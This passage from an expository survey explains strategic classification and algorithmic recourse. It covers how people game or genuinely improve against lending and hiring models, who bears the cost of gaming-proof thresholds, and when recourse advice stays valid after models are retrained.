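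Without some such assumption, the problem becomes very hard. Hardt and colleagues prove that when costs are ordinary distances, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a famous conjecture in computer science (P ≠ NP) is false. This holds even if the decision maker already knows exactly who is qualified. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) addresses the same difficulty with local optima, which are rules that small changes cannot improve. A bank redesigning its rule will probably have to settle for something similar.

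Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They modelled the cost of gaming as the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message. For example, a message meant to spread a malware link is of little use without the link. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were quite inaccurate. Spam suits the model unusually well, though, because nobody minds if spammers waste their effort, whereas wasted effort is a concern with loan applicants.

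### Who pays for the higher threshold

At a threshold of 1.0, every qualified person in the one-feature example is accepted at no cost. At 1.5, acceptance costs the qualified person at 1.2 0.6, and it costs someone just above 1.0 almost as much as acceptance is worth. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), by Milli, Miller and colleagues, defines the *social burden* as the minimum cost for a qualified person to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. If qualified people are spread evenly between 1.0 and 2.0, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 raises the burden from 0 to 0.25.

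Milli and colleagues prove that, in their model, any gain in the decision maker's accuracy from guarding against strategic applicants increases the burden on qualified ones.

Costs also differ between people. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study two groups, one of which has a higher cost for the same change. Suppose the cost per unit is 2 for group A and 4 for group B, and people in both groups are qualified from 1.0 up. A threshold of 1.5 classifies group A correctly but rejects qualified members of group B between 1.0 and 1.25, for whom reaching 1.5 costs more than it is worth. A threshold of 1.25 classifies group B correctly but admits unqualified members of group A from 0.75 up. Any threshold in between makes both kinds of mistake. Hu and colleagues prove that, in general, the decision maker's best rule also wrongly admits some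 of the low-cost group and wrongly excludes some of the high-cost group.

Their stranger result is that paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs can leave everyone but the decision maker worse off. In the example, suppose the bank is so averse to rejecting qualified people that it sets the threshold at 1.25. If it then covers a quarter of group B's costs, they fall from 4 to 3 per unit. Members of group B can now move further, so the bank can raise the threshold to 1.33 without losing any of the qualified ones. A member of group B at 1.2 used to pay 0.2 to be accepted and now pays 0.4, even with the subsidy. In group A, people between 0.75 and 0.83 lose their loans, and the others who have to move pay more. Only the bank gains, because it accepts fewer unqualified people.

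Such comparisons depend heavily on how one measures the burden. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts the effort that qualified people actually make, whereas Milli and colleagues count the effort they would need to make to be accepted, whether or not they make it. At a threshold of 1.5, with qualified people spread evenly from 1.0 to 2.0, the measure of Milli and colleagues gives 0.25 for group A and 0.5 for group B. Effort actually made is also 0.25 for group A but only 0.125 for group B, because half of the group B members who needed to move gave up. Counting only actual effort makes the group that loses more loans look better off, so the measure of Milli and colleagues seems more useful here.

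Milli and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing white and Black borrowers in a set of 301,536 US credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lenders typically require about 58 for their best rates. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) uses the scores of 116,000 white and 16,000 Black borrowers and finds that lending rules built to satisfy standard measures of fairness still impose higher costs on Black borrowers. The lender can remove this gap by adding a limit on it when choosing the rule. Both studies assume the cost of moving up the scale, since nobody has measured what it costs people to gain a point.

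### Hidden rules, imperfect responses and frequent updates

All of this assumes that applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly, and that the decision maker moves first. Later work questions each assumption.

Many lenders keep their scoring secret to prevent gaming. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies applicants who have to guess the rule. It defines the *price of opacity* as the difference between the decision maker's errors when the rule is hidden and its errors when the rule is public. In the one-feature example, suppose the bank secretly moves the threshold to 1.5 and applicants still believe it is 1.0. The person at 1.2 sees no reason to do anything, and the bank rejects them along with every other qualified person between 1.0 and 1.5. The rule only works if qualified people know that they have to move. The paper gives a condition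 under which the price of opacity is positive, in which case the decision maker should publish the rule in its own interest.

Out-of-date recourse advice can therefore be worse for both the bank and its applicants than full disclosure of the rule. A bank that redesigns its rule has good reason to tell people about the change if they were given advice about the old one.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, question the assumption that people respond perfectly. If everyone calculated exactly, every applicant between 1.0 and 1.5 would move to exactly 1.5, leaving an empty stretch below the threshold and a spike on it. Real data often don't look like this. They also show that if any share of people, however small, doesn't respond strategically, the model no longer has stable points, where the rule is the best one for the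 data it produces. The standard assumption leads to the rule with the highest social burden among a broad class of assumptions about how people behave. Their alternative lets people respond with some error, which makes the overall response smoother and the best rule less harsh.

A calculation with the one-feature example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a share $p$ of applicants respond perfectly and the others do nothing, and that applicants are spread evenly. A threshold $t$ between 1.0 and 1.5 wrongly admits responders who started between $t - 0.5$ and 1.0, and wrongly rejects non-responders between 1.0 and $t$. The number of errors is proportional to

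$$p\,(1.5 - t) + (1 - p)(t - 1)$$

This falls as $t$ rises if $p$ is more than half, and rises with $t$ if $p$ is less than half. The best threshold is therefore 1.5 if most people game the rule and 1.0 if most don't. Whether the applicant who was told to reach 1.0 stays accepted depends on what the bank believes about everyone else.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, question who moves first. They argue that it depends on who adapts faster. A decision maker that updates its model much more often than people can change their features is really the one responding, and the applicants are the ones who commit. Such a reversal can be better for both sides. Roughly, if the bank always refits its threshold to wherever people have moved, applicants as a group gain nothing by gaming, so they may as well stay where they are, and the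 bank can leave the threshold at 1.0. This needs applicants to behave as a group, though. A single applicant, who needs two years to change jobs while the bank refits every month, has no influence over the threshold and no settled rule to respond to. (What repeated refitting converges to, if anything, is a separate question.)

### When honest recourse lowers accuracy

So far the decision maker has guarded against people who look better without improving. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) show in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that recourse can make decisions less accurate even when everyone who follows it really improves.

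Fokkema and colleagues separate two extreme cases. In the *compliant* case, a person who moves to a new position has the same chance of a good outcome as the people who were already there. In the *defiant* case, their chance stays the same as before they moved, as when a patient takes cough drops before a Covid screening based on symptoms. They avoid calling the defiant case "gaming", because someone can follow advice in good faith and still not change their prospects.

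Take a rejected applicant with a 10% chance of repaying. The lender is right to reject them 90% of the time. Least-cost recourse takes them to the decision boundary, where, for a classifier that makes as few errors as possible, the chance of repaying is 50%. The lender now accepts them and is wrong half the time. If they are defiant, it is wrong 90% of the time. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for the best possible classifier the overall error rate rises by

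$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{follows}) - P(\text{follows},\, Y = 1) \quad \text{(compliant)}$$

$$P(\text{follows},\, Y = -1) - P(\text{follows},\, Y = 1) \quad \text{(defiant)}$$

where "follows" means that the person was rejected and then carried out the recourse, and $Y$ is the outcome they would have had without it. Neither amount can be negative, because the best classifier only rejects people who are more likely than not to have a bad outcome. The proof assumes that the chance of a good outcome is exactly one half along the boundary and that larger changes take more effort.

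In the paper's simplest example, qualified and unqualified people are equal in number and have overlapping feature distributions. The error rate without recourse is about 12%. If all rejected people follow their recourse, it rises to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant case, where the lender accepts everyone and half of them default.

Fokkema and colleagues also prove a version with weaker conditions, since real classifiers are not optimal. If the chance of a good outcome at the boundary is within $\varepsilon$ of one half, honest recourse still raises the error rate as long as at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ of the people who follow it would have had a bad outcome without it. Any reasonably accurate classifier should meet this condition.

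Their experiments mostly agree. On two of three artificial datasets, the error rate rose for all ten classifiers they tried, with logistic regression going from 13% to 32% on one of them. On the third, logistic regression's error fell from 52% to 36%, because the true pattern was a circle inside a ring and a straight boundary was worse than guessing. On US census data, with the search method of Wachter and colleagues, the error rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression and from 18% to 76% for naive Bayes, a simple probability model, but fell from 15% to 5% for boosted trees. Nobody knows how the people in the real data would have turned out after the change, so these figures depend on a separate classifier, which the researchers trained on held-out records and whose probabilities they used to generate the outcomes.

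Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse isn't reliably beneficial and that the field should rethink it. That seems too strong for the compliant case, and they say themselves that the conclusions might change if the two sides have different losses. A lender that sets its cutoff where a loan just breaks even makes about nothing on someone who honestly reaches the cutoff, the same as if it had rejected them. Its error rate goes up because it is no longer sure whether this person will repay, but it hasn't lost money, and the applicant's chance of repaying has gone from 10% to 50%. In the defiant case the lender does lose money, and their argument is much harder to answer.

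A decision maker that knows it must offer recourse can also plan for it. Suppose everyone within a distance $D$ of the boundary will follow their advice. The decision maker can push the boundary back by $D$, so that the people who now have to move are ones it already wanted to accept, and the people it wanted to reject are too far away to try. In the one-feature example, where $D$ is 0.5, this moves the boundary from 1.0 to 1.5. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, in the defiant case, the lowest achievable error rate is the same with recourse as without it. The bank accepts the same people as before, and recourse only adds work.

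In the compliant case, the same shift can reduce errors, because the people who are accepted have really improved. A bank, for example, lends to the same customers, but some must first lower their risk of default. In either case, someone who acted on advice issued before the shift is still rejected, even if they really improved, unless they moved at least $D$ past the old boundary.

### How people respond to published rules in practice

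There is good evidence that people change what they show a decision maker. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of Colombia, where officials learned the eligibility rule for a welfare program and the resulting manipulation came to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Another study it cites found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer.

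The best test of a strategic rule on real people is an experiment in Kenya, described most fully in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). The researchers built a smartphone app that imitated Kenya's digital lenders, which decide whether to lend based on how applicants use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding, and one scammer had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and take \$30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to the app's predictions.

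They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi and ran the experiment in weekly rounds:

1. In control weeks, participants got a fixed payment and used their phones normally.
2. In simple weeks, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call received. This measured how easily people could change each behavior.
3. In complex weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, a high earner. It used either a standard rule or a "strategy-robust" one that took the measured costs into account, and either kept the formula secret or disclosed it.

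According to the paper's 2026 online appendix, people in the disclosed condition saw the formula in plain language and sliders that showed what different behavior would earn. Nobody who had seen the disclosed formula for a characteristic later got the secret version for that characteristic.

People responded to the simple payments, but much more for some behaviors than others. The number of texts sent was 49 times as responsive as the number of people called during working hours, although the estimate for texts is imprecise. The researchers also estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy to change their behavior as someone at the 10th, the kind of gap that Hu and colleagues worry about.

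The standard rule for income weighted texts heavily. The robust rule reduced the weight on outgoing texts from 0.40 to 0.11 cents per text and dropped incoming texts, but kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake. The table shows the average gap between the payments and what the researchers would have paid if they had known people's true characteristics, across all the characteristics they tested.

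| Typical error in payment, US dollars | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Forecast for a disclosed formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Disclosure made the standard rule 23% less accurate. The disclosed robust rule was 9.3% less accurate than the secret standard rule. Earlier drafts reported losses of 23% and about 8% (2020) and 17% and 6% (*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, 2023), so the robust rule lost much less accuracy each time. For income alone, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance, with fewer than 100 person-weeks for each rule.

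Secrecy mattered too. When the researchers kept the formula secret, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the rule rewarded, so people who wanted to look rich mostly didn't know how. When the researchers disclosed it, the share rose to 75.4%. Recourse tells people which features to change, so an organisation that gives it should probably expect a response closer to the one under disclosure.

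The experiment provides only limited evidence about lending. Sending fewer texts for a week doesn't raise a person's income or intelligence, so the experiment contains only gaming, and the phone data predicted these characteristics poorly to begin with (explaining about 3% of the variation). The experiment also didn't test whether lenders change their rules in this way. The 2023 draft reports that several lenders simply restricted lending after people gamed their systems.

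The last row of the table bears on the argument about imperfect responses, because people gamed the standard rule much less than the researchers' model assumed. The model predicted that disclosure would raise the rule's error to \$7.78, but the actual figure was \$4.64. A lender that relied on such a forecast would probably raise its threshold too far and turn away both qualified people who hadn't gamed the rule and previously rejected applicants who had since done exactly what the lender told them to do.

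## Gaming and improvement: which changes a later model still rewards

A rejected loan applicant can reach the threshold through *improvement*, which changes the quality that the model predicts, such as the likelihood of repaying, or through *gaming*, which changes only the score. The model in use when the person acts accepts both. A later model trained on people's actual outcomes should keep accepting those who improved and stop accepting those who gamed. Recourse should therefore survive an update more often if it makes people better qualified, but it is often hard to know which changes do that.

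### How the weights in a rule direct effort

Suppose a teacher grades students on an exam and an essay. An hour of study adds 1 point to both marks, while an hour of copying from the internet adds 3 points to the essay. If the two marks count equally, study earns 2 points an hour and copying earns 3, so a student who cares only about the grade will copy. If the exam counts three times as much as the essay, study earns 4 and copying still earns 3, so the student will study. The student will study whenever the exam counts more than twice as much as the essay.

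The example is a small case of a model that Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) set out in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* A person has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several actions. The evaluator can't see the actions, only the features that they produce:

$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\, x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the effort spent on action $j$, $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much that action contributes to feature $i$, and $f_i$ is an increasing function with diminishing returns. The evaluator picks a rule that turns the features into a score, and the person divides their effort among the actions to get the highest score.

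If the student can also cheat on the exam, adding 3 points an hour to that mark, no choice of weights makes study the best use of time. Twenty minutes of cheating and twenty minutes of copying raise both marks as much as an hour of study does. But if an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, matching it takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying, or 80 minutes in total. With equal weights, study then adds 4 points an hour against 3 for either kind of dishonesty, even though dishonesty is still the quickest way to raise either mark alone.

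Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can encourage an action unless some mix of other actions would produce features at least as good with less effort. They also prove that if any rule that rewards higher features can encourage an action, a simple weighted sum of the features can too.

In the original example, suppose the pass mark is a total of 100 and a student has 47 on both the exam and the essay. The quickest recourse is two hours of copying, which raises the essay to 53 and leaves the exam at 47. Three hours of study would raise both to 50. The teacher then changes the weights to 1.5 for the exam and 0.5 for the essay, keeping the pass mark at 100. A student who copied now scores 97 and fails, while one who studied still scores 100 and passes.

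The model assumes that the evaluator knows how much each action adds to each feature. It also assumes that people always want a higher score, whereas someone seeking recourse only needs to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) is closer to recourse, since its applicants work only until they are reasonably likely to pass and may not fully understand the rule.

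### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

A teacher knows that copying teaches students nothing, but an employer may not know whether the behavior it rewards makes applicants better at the job. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) imagine a software company that gives applicants credit for contributing to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. The company's data could look the same either way, but rewarding contributions would produce better engineers only in the first case.

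They define the improvement that a rule $f$ produces as

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[L^p] - \mathbb{E}[L]$$

where $L$ is a person's qualification before they respond to the rule and $L^p$ is their qualification afterwards. If $I(f)$ is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules with a positive $I(f)$ can also work out which variables cause which. Suppose a procedure either returns such a rule or reports that none exists. Take two variables known to be linked, such as contributions and skill, treat skill as the outcome, and set the costs so that people can change only their contributions. If contributions cause skill, some rule will lead people to improve, and the procedure will return one. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions won't affect skill, so the procedure will report that none exists.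 Repeating this test for every link recovers the direction of each one.

Observational data alone can't settle these causal directions in general, so a decision maker who has only past applications can't be sure of encouraging improvement. The proof assumes that some change to a cause always raises its effect on average, which holds in a broad class of causal models but not all. Miller and colleagues stress that the task is still possible, since experiments can reveal causes. Intuition is a poor substitute for experiments. For instance, they cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive, though it sounds plausible that it would.

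A decision maker can't solve the problem just by dropping the effect features, either. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the rule scores only an effect feature, but people still improve because working on the cause makes the effect easier to raise. An engineer might find that taking a course is the easiest way to start contributing to difficult projects. Whether a rule encourages gaming therefore depends on how hard each change is to make, as well as on what causes what.

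*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) goes further and argues against sorting features into causes and effects at all, because the same observed feature can change for different reasons. The essay mark, for example, rises with both study and copying. The wording of an organisation's advice therefore matters. A counterfactual explanation always takes the form of a target such as "Raise your essay mark to 53", which leaves the student free to copy.

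### Two kinds of shift

Once people respond to a rule, the data for the next model can change in two ways. The mix of applicants can change, so that more of them have a degree, for example. What a feature indicates can also change, so that people with a degree are less likely to be qualified than before. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows which change to expect from which features.

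For effect features, both change. People who move to a new value $x'$ bring their old qualifications with them, so the share of qualified people there becomes an average over the places they came from:

$$P'(L = 1 \mid x') = \sum_{x \,\to\, x'} \frac{P(x)}{P'(x')}\, P(L = 1 \mid x)$$

Suppose that 40 of 100 applicants are very active on GitHub, and that 75% of those 40 are good engineers, compared with 20% of the other 60. Then 45 of the less active applicants, chosen at random, automate their activity. The active group now has 85 members, of whom 30 + 9 = 39 are good engineers, or 46%. An employer that interviews only applicants with at least an even chance of being good would now reject the whole group, including the 30 good engineers who were already active.

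If the 45 had instead earned a degree that really teaches the skills, and 75% of degree holders are good engineers, the figure would stay at about 75%. More applicants would have degrees, but a degree would mean what it meant before, so a retrained model should still accept the people who earned one. This requires that the unobserved causes of skill, such as talent, are unrelated to having a degree. If talented people are more likely to take degrees, the newcomers will do less well than earlier graduates. (König, Fokkema and colleagues later proved a version of this result for recourse itself.)

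Signals that people can buy or automate are the most exposed to gaming. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score without becoming better able to repay. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention restaurants that pay for good reviews or pay people to check in. They suggest that a review site should weigh ratings and visits together, because better food raises both, while each kind of payment raises only one.

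Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested a training method that allows for both kinds of shift. They used public data on card fraud and spam, simulated how users would respond, and generated the "true" outcomes with their own model. On the fraud data, an ordinary classifier was 67% accurate once users had responded, and retraining it every round raised this to 76%. A rule that treated every change as gaming reached 78%, and their method reached 88%. Their method did better largely because it encouraged real change. Under it, a net 12% of users moved from a bad outcome to a good one, compared with less than 1% under the other rules.

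The rule that produced this gain in accuracy made users better qualified but left them worse off overall. Their average benefit from the decisions, minus the effort they put in, fell from 0.25 under the ordinary classifier to −0.65.

On the spam data, Horowitz and Rosenfeld altered one feature so that a moderate amount of it improved the outcome and too much made it worse. The rule that treated every change as gaming led users to overshoot, and about 7% of them went from a good outcome to a bad one. Under the assumption that every change was gaming, the rule was 91% accurate, but its actual accuracy was 84%. Advice to raise a causal feature can go wrong in the same way if it takes people beyond the range in the original data.

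A decision maker will often mislabel some causes as effects or the reverse. When Horowitz and Rosenfeld mislabelled features on purpose, their method's accuracy fell slowly and ended no lower than that of the rule that ignored causes. Discarding the mislabelled features reduced accuracy much more.

### Three kinds of recourse

The researchers above redesign the rule, but the other option is to keep it and change the advice. Later comparisons use the three kinds of recourse already defined, which also differ in how much causal knowledge they require.

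| Kind of recourse | The easiest change that satisfies | What it must know about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | $f(x') = \text{accept}$ | Nothing |
| Causal recourse | $P(\hat{L}(X^p) = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t_r$ | How the features affect one another |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | $P(L^p = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t_r$ | How the features affect one another and the outcome |

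As before, $\hat{L}$ is the model's decision and $L^p$ is whether the person is really qualified after acting.

Karimi and colleagues illustrate the step from counterfactual explanations to causal recourse with a bank that lends when salary plus five times savings reaches \$225,000. An applicant earns \$75,000 and has \$25,000 saved, which gives \$200,000. The counterfactual explanations are a salary of \$100,000 or savings of \$30,000. But suppose people in this population save 30% of their salary, plus or minus a personal amount:

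1. Work out the personal amount from the applicant's current figures. Here it is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = \$2,500.
2. Set the salary to a new value, such as \$85,000.
3. Recompute whatever depends on it. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = \$28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = \$225,000.

A raise of \$10,000 is therefore enough, rather than \$25,000. This calculation requires the exact equation linking salary to savings and assumes that no hidden factor affects both. It doesn't require knowing whether salary or savings makes people more likely to repay.

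Improvement-focused recourse does need to know that. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, propose two versions. The individual version uses all of the person's current features and requires the full set of causal equations. The group version requires only a diagram of what affects what, again with no hidden common causes, and replaces the condition in the table with

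$$P(L^p = 1 \mid do(a),\, x_{G_a}) \ge t_r$$

where $G_a$ is the set of features that the action doesn't affect. Suppose a hospital screens visitors for Covid risk and the action is getting vaccinated. The group version might then give the chance that vaccination works for people who share the visitor's postcode, but it ignores the visitor's current symptoms, which the action could change.

Neither version requires the current model to accept the person. Acceptance follows if the model is accurate, meaning that its average score for people who take the action equals their real chance of being qualified, $\gamma$. Let $\eta$ be the share of them whom the model accepts and $t$ the threshold. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most $t$, so $\gamma \le \eta + t(1 - \eta)$, which rearranges to

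$$\eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, advice that makes people qualified with probability 0.95 gives them at least a 90% chance of acceptance. If that probability is 0.75, the guarantee falls to 50%. The group version works with the best ordinary model, because changing only the causes of the outcome doesn't alter how the features predict it. The individual version needs a special model that also uses the person's original features and the actions they took.

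König and colleagues compared the three kinds on four artificial or partly artificial datasets, where they could compute what would really happen to each person. In the three datasets where gaming was possible, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse improved almost nobody. On the hiring data, both recommended only changes to the GitHub profile. In the fourth dataset, every feature was a cause, and causal recourse improved about half the people who followed it, because it took them only to the threshold of 0.5.

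They also checked the recourses against other models with similar error rates trained on the same data. These models were unlikely to accept people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, while acceptance of those who had followed improvement-focused recourse barely changed. This supports the view that improvement survives updates better, but the test is narrow. It left out the effect of people acting on the advice, because the other models were trained on the original data. The researchers also gave every method correct causal knowledge, which real lenders rarely have.

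Improvement also takes more effort than gaming, and if the employer never updates its model, the extra effort doesn't raise the applicant's chance of an interview. König and colleagues reply that an organisation that promises to honour advice that doesn't improve people commits itself to decisions it knows are wrong, and that without such a promise, applicants who follow the advice may waste their effort. They accept that someone who wants to challenge a decision still needs a plain counterfactual explanation, such as one showing that a different country of origin would have changed the result.

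### Rules that allow for both

The rules in the previous section raised the threshold because they treated every change as gaming. In that section's one-feature example, people qualify at 1.0 and can move up by at most 0.5. If every change is real, all thresholds from 1.0 to 1.5 classify everyone correctly, because anyone who reaches them has become qualified. But at a threshold of 1.0, people who started between 0.5 and 1.0 become qualified, whereas none of them do at 1.5. A bank that wrongly assumes gaming and raises the threshold loses these customers and invalidates the recourse of people who had become qualified.

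In practice, qualification is uncertain. People who stop at the ordinary threshold have only an even chance of a good outcome, so a somewhat higher threshold can still make sense. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove that with one feature, the most accurate threshold when changes are real lies between the ordinary threshold and the gaming-proof one (it may equal either). For many features, they train a rule that estimates how likely each person's change is to make them qualified. The table shows the rule's error rate after people respond. The brackets show how many people became qualified out of all who changed their features.

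| Dataset | Ordinary rule | Gaming-proof rule | Improvement-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 38.9% (35 of 141) | 32.5% (17 of 44) | 22.0% (47 of 92) |
| US census incomes, newer | 40.6% (1,330 of 4,091) | 19.5% (725 of 794) | 6.4% (2,310 of 2,640) |
| US census incomes, older | 62.4% (153 of 1,168) | 15.5% (128 of 197) | 15.8% (104 of 147) |
| Law school | 5.3% (31 of 62) | 30.1% (9 of 13) | 4.7% (41 of 69) |

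Ordinary rules lead many people to change their features, but few of them improve, and gaming-proof rules mostly discourage people from trying. These results depend on the assumption that people who change their features are as likely to be qualified as those who already had the same features. This excludes gaming such as automated GitHub activity and dummy credit cards. The outcomes are also estimated with a statistical model, since nobody observed what would have happened to these people.

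A lender that can't estimate how real the changes are may have to choose between the ordinary rule and the gaming-proof one anyway. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the best gaming-proof rule is at least as accurate as the best ordinary one, even when the changes are real. This needn't hold for the rules a lender trains. In the law-school results, the gaming-proof rule made almost six times as many errors as the ordinary one.

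Avasarala and colleagues drop the assumption that every change is real. They model an action's effects on the features separately from its effects on the outcome, so opening a dummy account can raise the score without affecting repayment. On credit data, accounting for these effects produced models that gave people less reason to manipulate features that don't cause repayment. Naggita's thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), studies rules for people who can both game and improve, aiming to accept as many qualified people as possible while accepting few unqualified ones.

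Encouraging improvement can also favour one group over another. In *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025), an outside body decides which changes are desirable, and the decision maker limits how unequally its rule encourages them across two groups. On census data, this limit reduced accuracy most when the groups already differed in the desirable features. For example, if the desirable change is more education, encouraging both groups equally is likely to reduce accuracy most where their schooling differs most.

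### Learning what works from the results

All the methods so far need causal knowledge or an assumption that replaces it. An organisation that gives advice could instead learn what works by tracking what happens to the people who follow it. *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement* (Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) treats recourse as an online learning problem, in which applicants arrive one after another and the system chooses an action for each.

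Kanamori and colleagues propose two methods. One is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses among options for each person, observes the result only of the option it chose, and gradually favors options that work for similar people. The other uses Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical estimate of how well each action would work and uses it to decide what to try next. In their experiments, both could give advice that improved real outcomes to more people than existing methods did.

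This is a way around the obstacle Miller and colleagues identified, because each piece of advice that someone follows is a small experiment. It works best where results come quickly. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and by then it will have given the same untested advice to many others.

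## When many people follow the advice: recourse that invalidates itself

When an employer gives the same advice to many rejected applicants, those who follow it change the data on which the employer will train its next model. That model can then reject them, even if nothing outside the system changes. König and colleagues call such recourse *performative*, meaning that giving it alters the situation it describes. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, they work out when recourse remains valid despite its own effects.

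### What the next model learns from

They assume that the decision maker refits the model on a mixture of old and returning applicants:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x, l) = \alpha\, P_{\text{old}}(x, l) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{returning}}(x, l)$$

A share $\alpha$ of the records describes the original applicants, both accepted and rejected, before recourse. The rest describes the rejected applicants after they carried out their recourse. Each $P$ gives the proportion of its records that have features $x$ and qualification $l$, which is 1 for a qualified person and 0 otherwise. The updated model accepts everyone whose probability of being qualified, given their features, is at least $t_c$ in the mixture. König and colleagues keep $t_c$ fixed and assume that both models estimate these probabilities perfectly, so ordinary retraining noise causes none of the failures they find.

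Take all the people who end up with the same features $x$. Let $h$ be the share of qualified people among those who were there from the start, $q$ the share among the returning applicants who have moved there, and $r$ the returning applicants' share of the whole group. The updated model's estimate for everyone in the group is $(1-r)h + rq$. If $h$ is at or above the threshold and $q$ is below it, the estimate falls below $t_c$ once

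$$r > \frac{h - t_c}{h - q}$$

In the earlier GitHub example, $h$ was 75%, $q$ was 20% and the threshold was 50%, so the limit is 45% of the group, and the 34th person to join the 40 original members exceeds it. Least-cost recourse stops at the boundary, where $h$ equals $t_c$ and the limit is zero, so even a few returning applicants can invalidate it if too few of them are qualified. A buffer raises the limit but does not remove it.

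König and colleagues call recourse *performatively valid* if the updated model accepts every set of features that the original model accepted, whatever the value of $\alpha$. This requirement is strict because it covers the case where all the records come from returning applicants. The updated estimate is then $q$, so for each set of features that returning applicants end up with, a share of at least $t_c$ of them must be qualified. The requirement also protects people who had those features all along, because they get the same score as people who have just acquired them.

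One condition guarantees performative validity. Among people who have the same features afterwards, knowing whether someone acted on advice, and what they did, must add nothing to the prediction of whether they are qualified:

$$A \perp L^p \mid X^p$$

Here $A$ is the action, $L^p$ and $X^p$ are the person's qualification and features after it, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". Accepted applicants get no advice and change nothing, so the share of them who are qualified stays the same. If having acted carries no information about qualification, the returning applicants must have the same share, and the estimate doesn't change. Fokkema and colleagues call this case compliant. The condition is stronger than recourse needs, since the advice also remains valid if returning applicants are better qualified than the people they join, or somewhat worse but still above the threshold.

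### How advice comes to carry information

König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables, the condition can fail in only two ways. The first is that the advice depends on effect features, either because the model uses them to decide whom to reject or because the recourse method uses them to choose an action. The second is that the advice tells people to change effect features. Under the same assumption, an employer meets the condition if it doesn't use GitHub activity to make decisions or choose its advice, and never recommends more of it.

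The proof uses a causal diagram that contains every applicant twice, before and after acting. The action links the two copies, as do unobserved influences, such as talent, that may persist between applications. Once the features after acting are known, information can flow between the action and the person's qualification only along paths that use an effect feature in one of these two ways. An open path makes a failure possible but not certain, so König and colleagues construct an example of each kind.

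### A degree that stops counting

In their degree example, what makes someone a good engineer is partly an unobserved trait, autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one need more than 0.55. Half of the applicants have a degree, and all of those are active on GitHub. Among the others, only the qualified are active. For 1,000 applicants and a threshold of 50%, this gives:

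| Group | Applicants | Qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, active on GitHub | 500 | 275 (55%) | accept |
| No degree, active on GitHub | 225 | 225 (100%) | accept |
| No degree, not active | 275 | 0 (0%) | reject |

The employer tells the 275 rejected applicants to get a degree. This is good advice for those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55, because a degree makes them qualified. But they are only 0.10/0.55, or about 18%, of the rejected group. The rest still fall short after years of study, though on paper they all look like the original degree holders.

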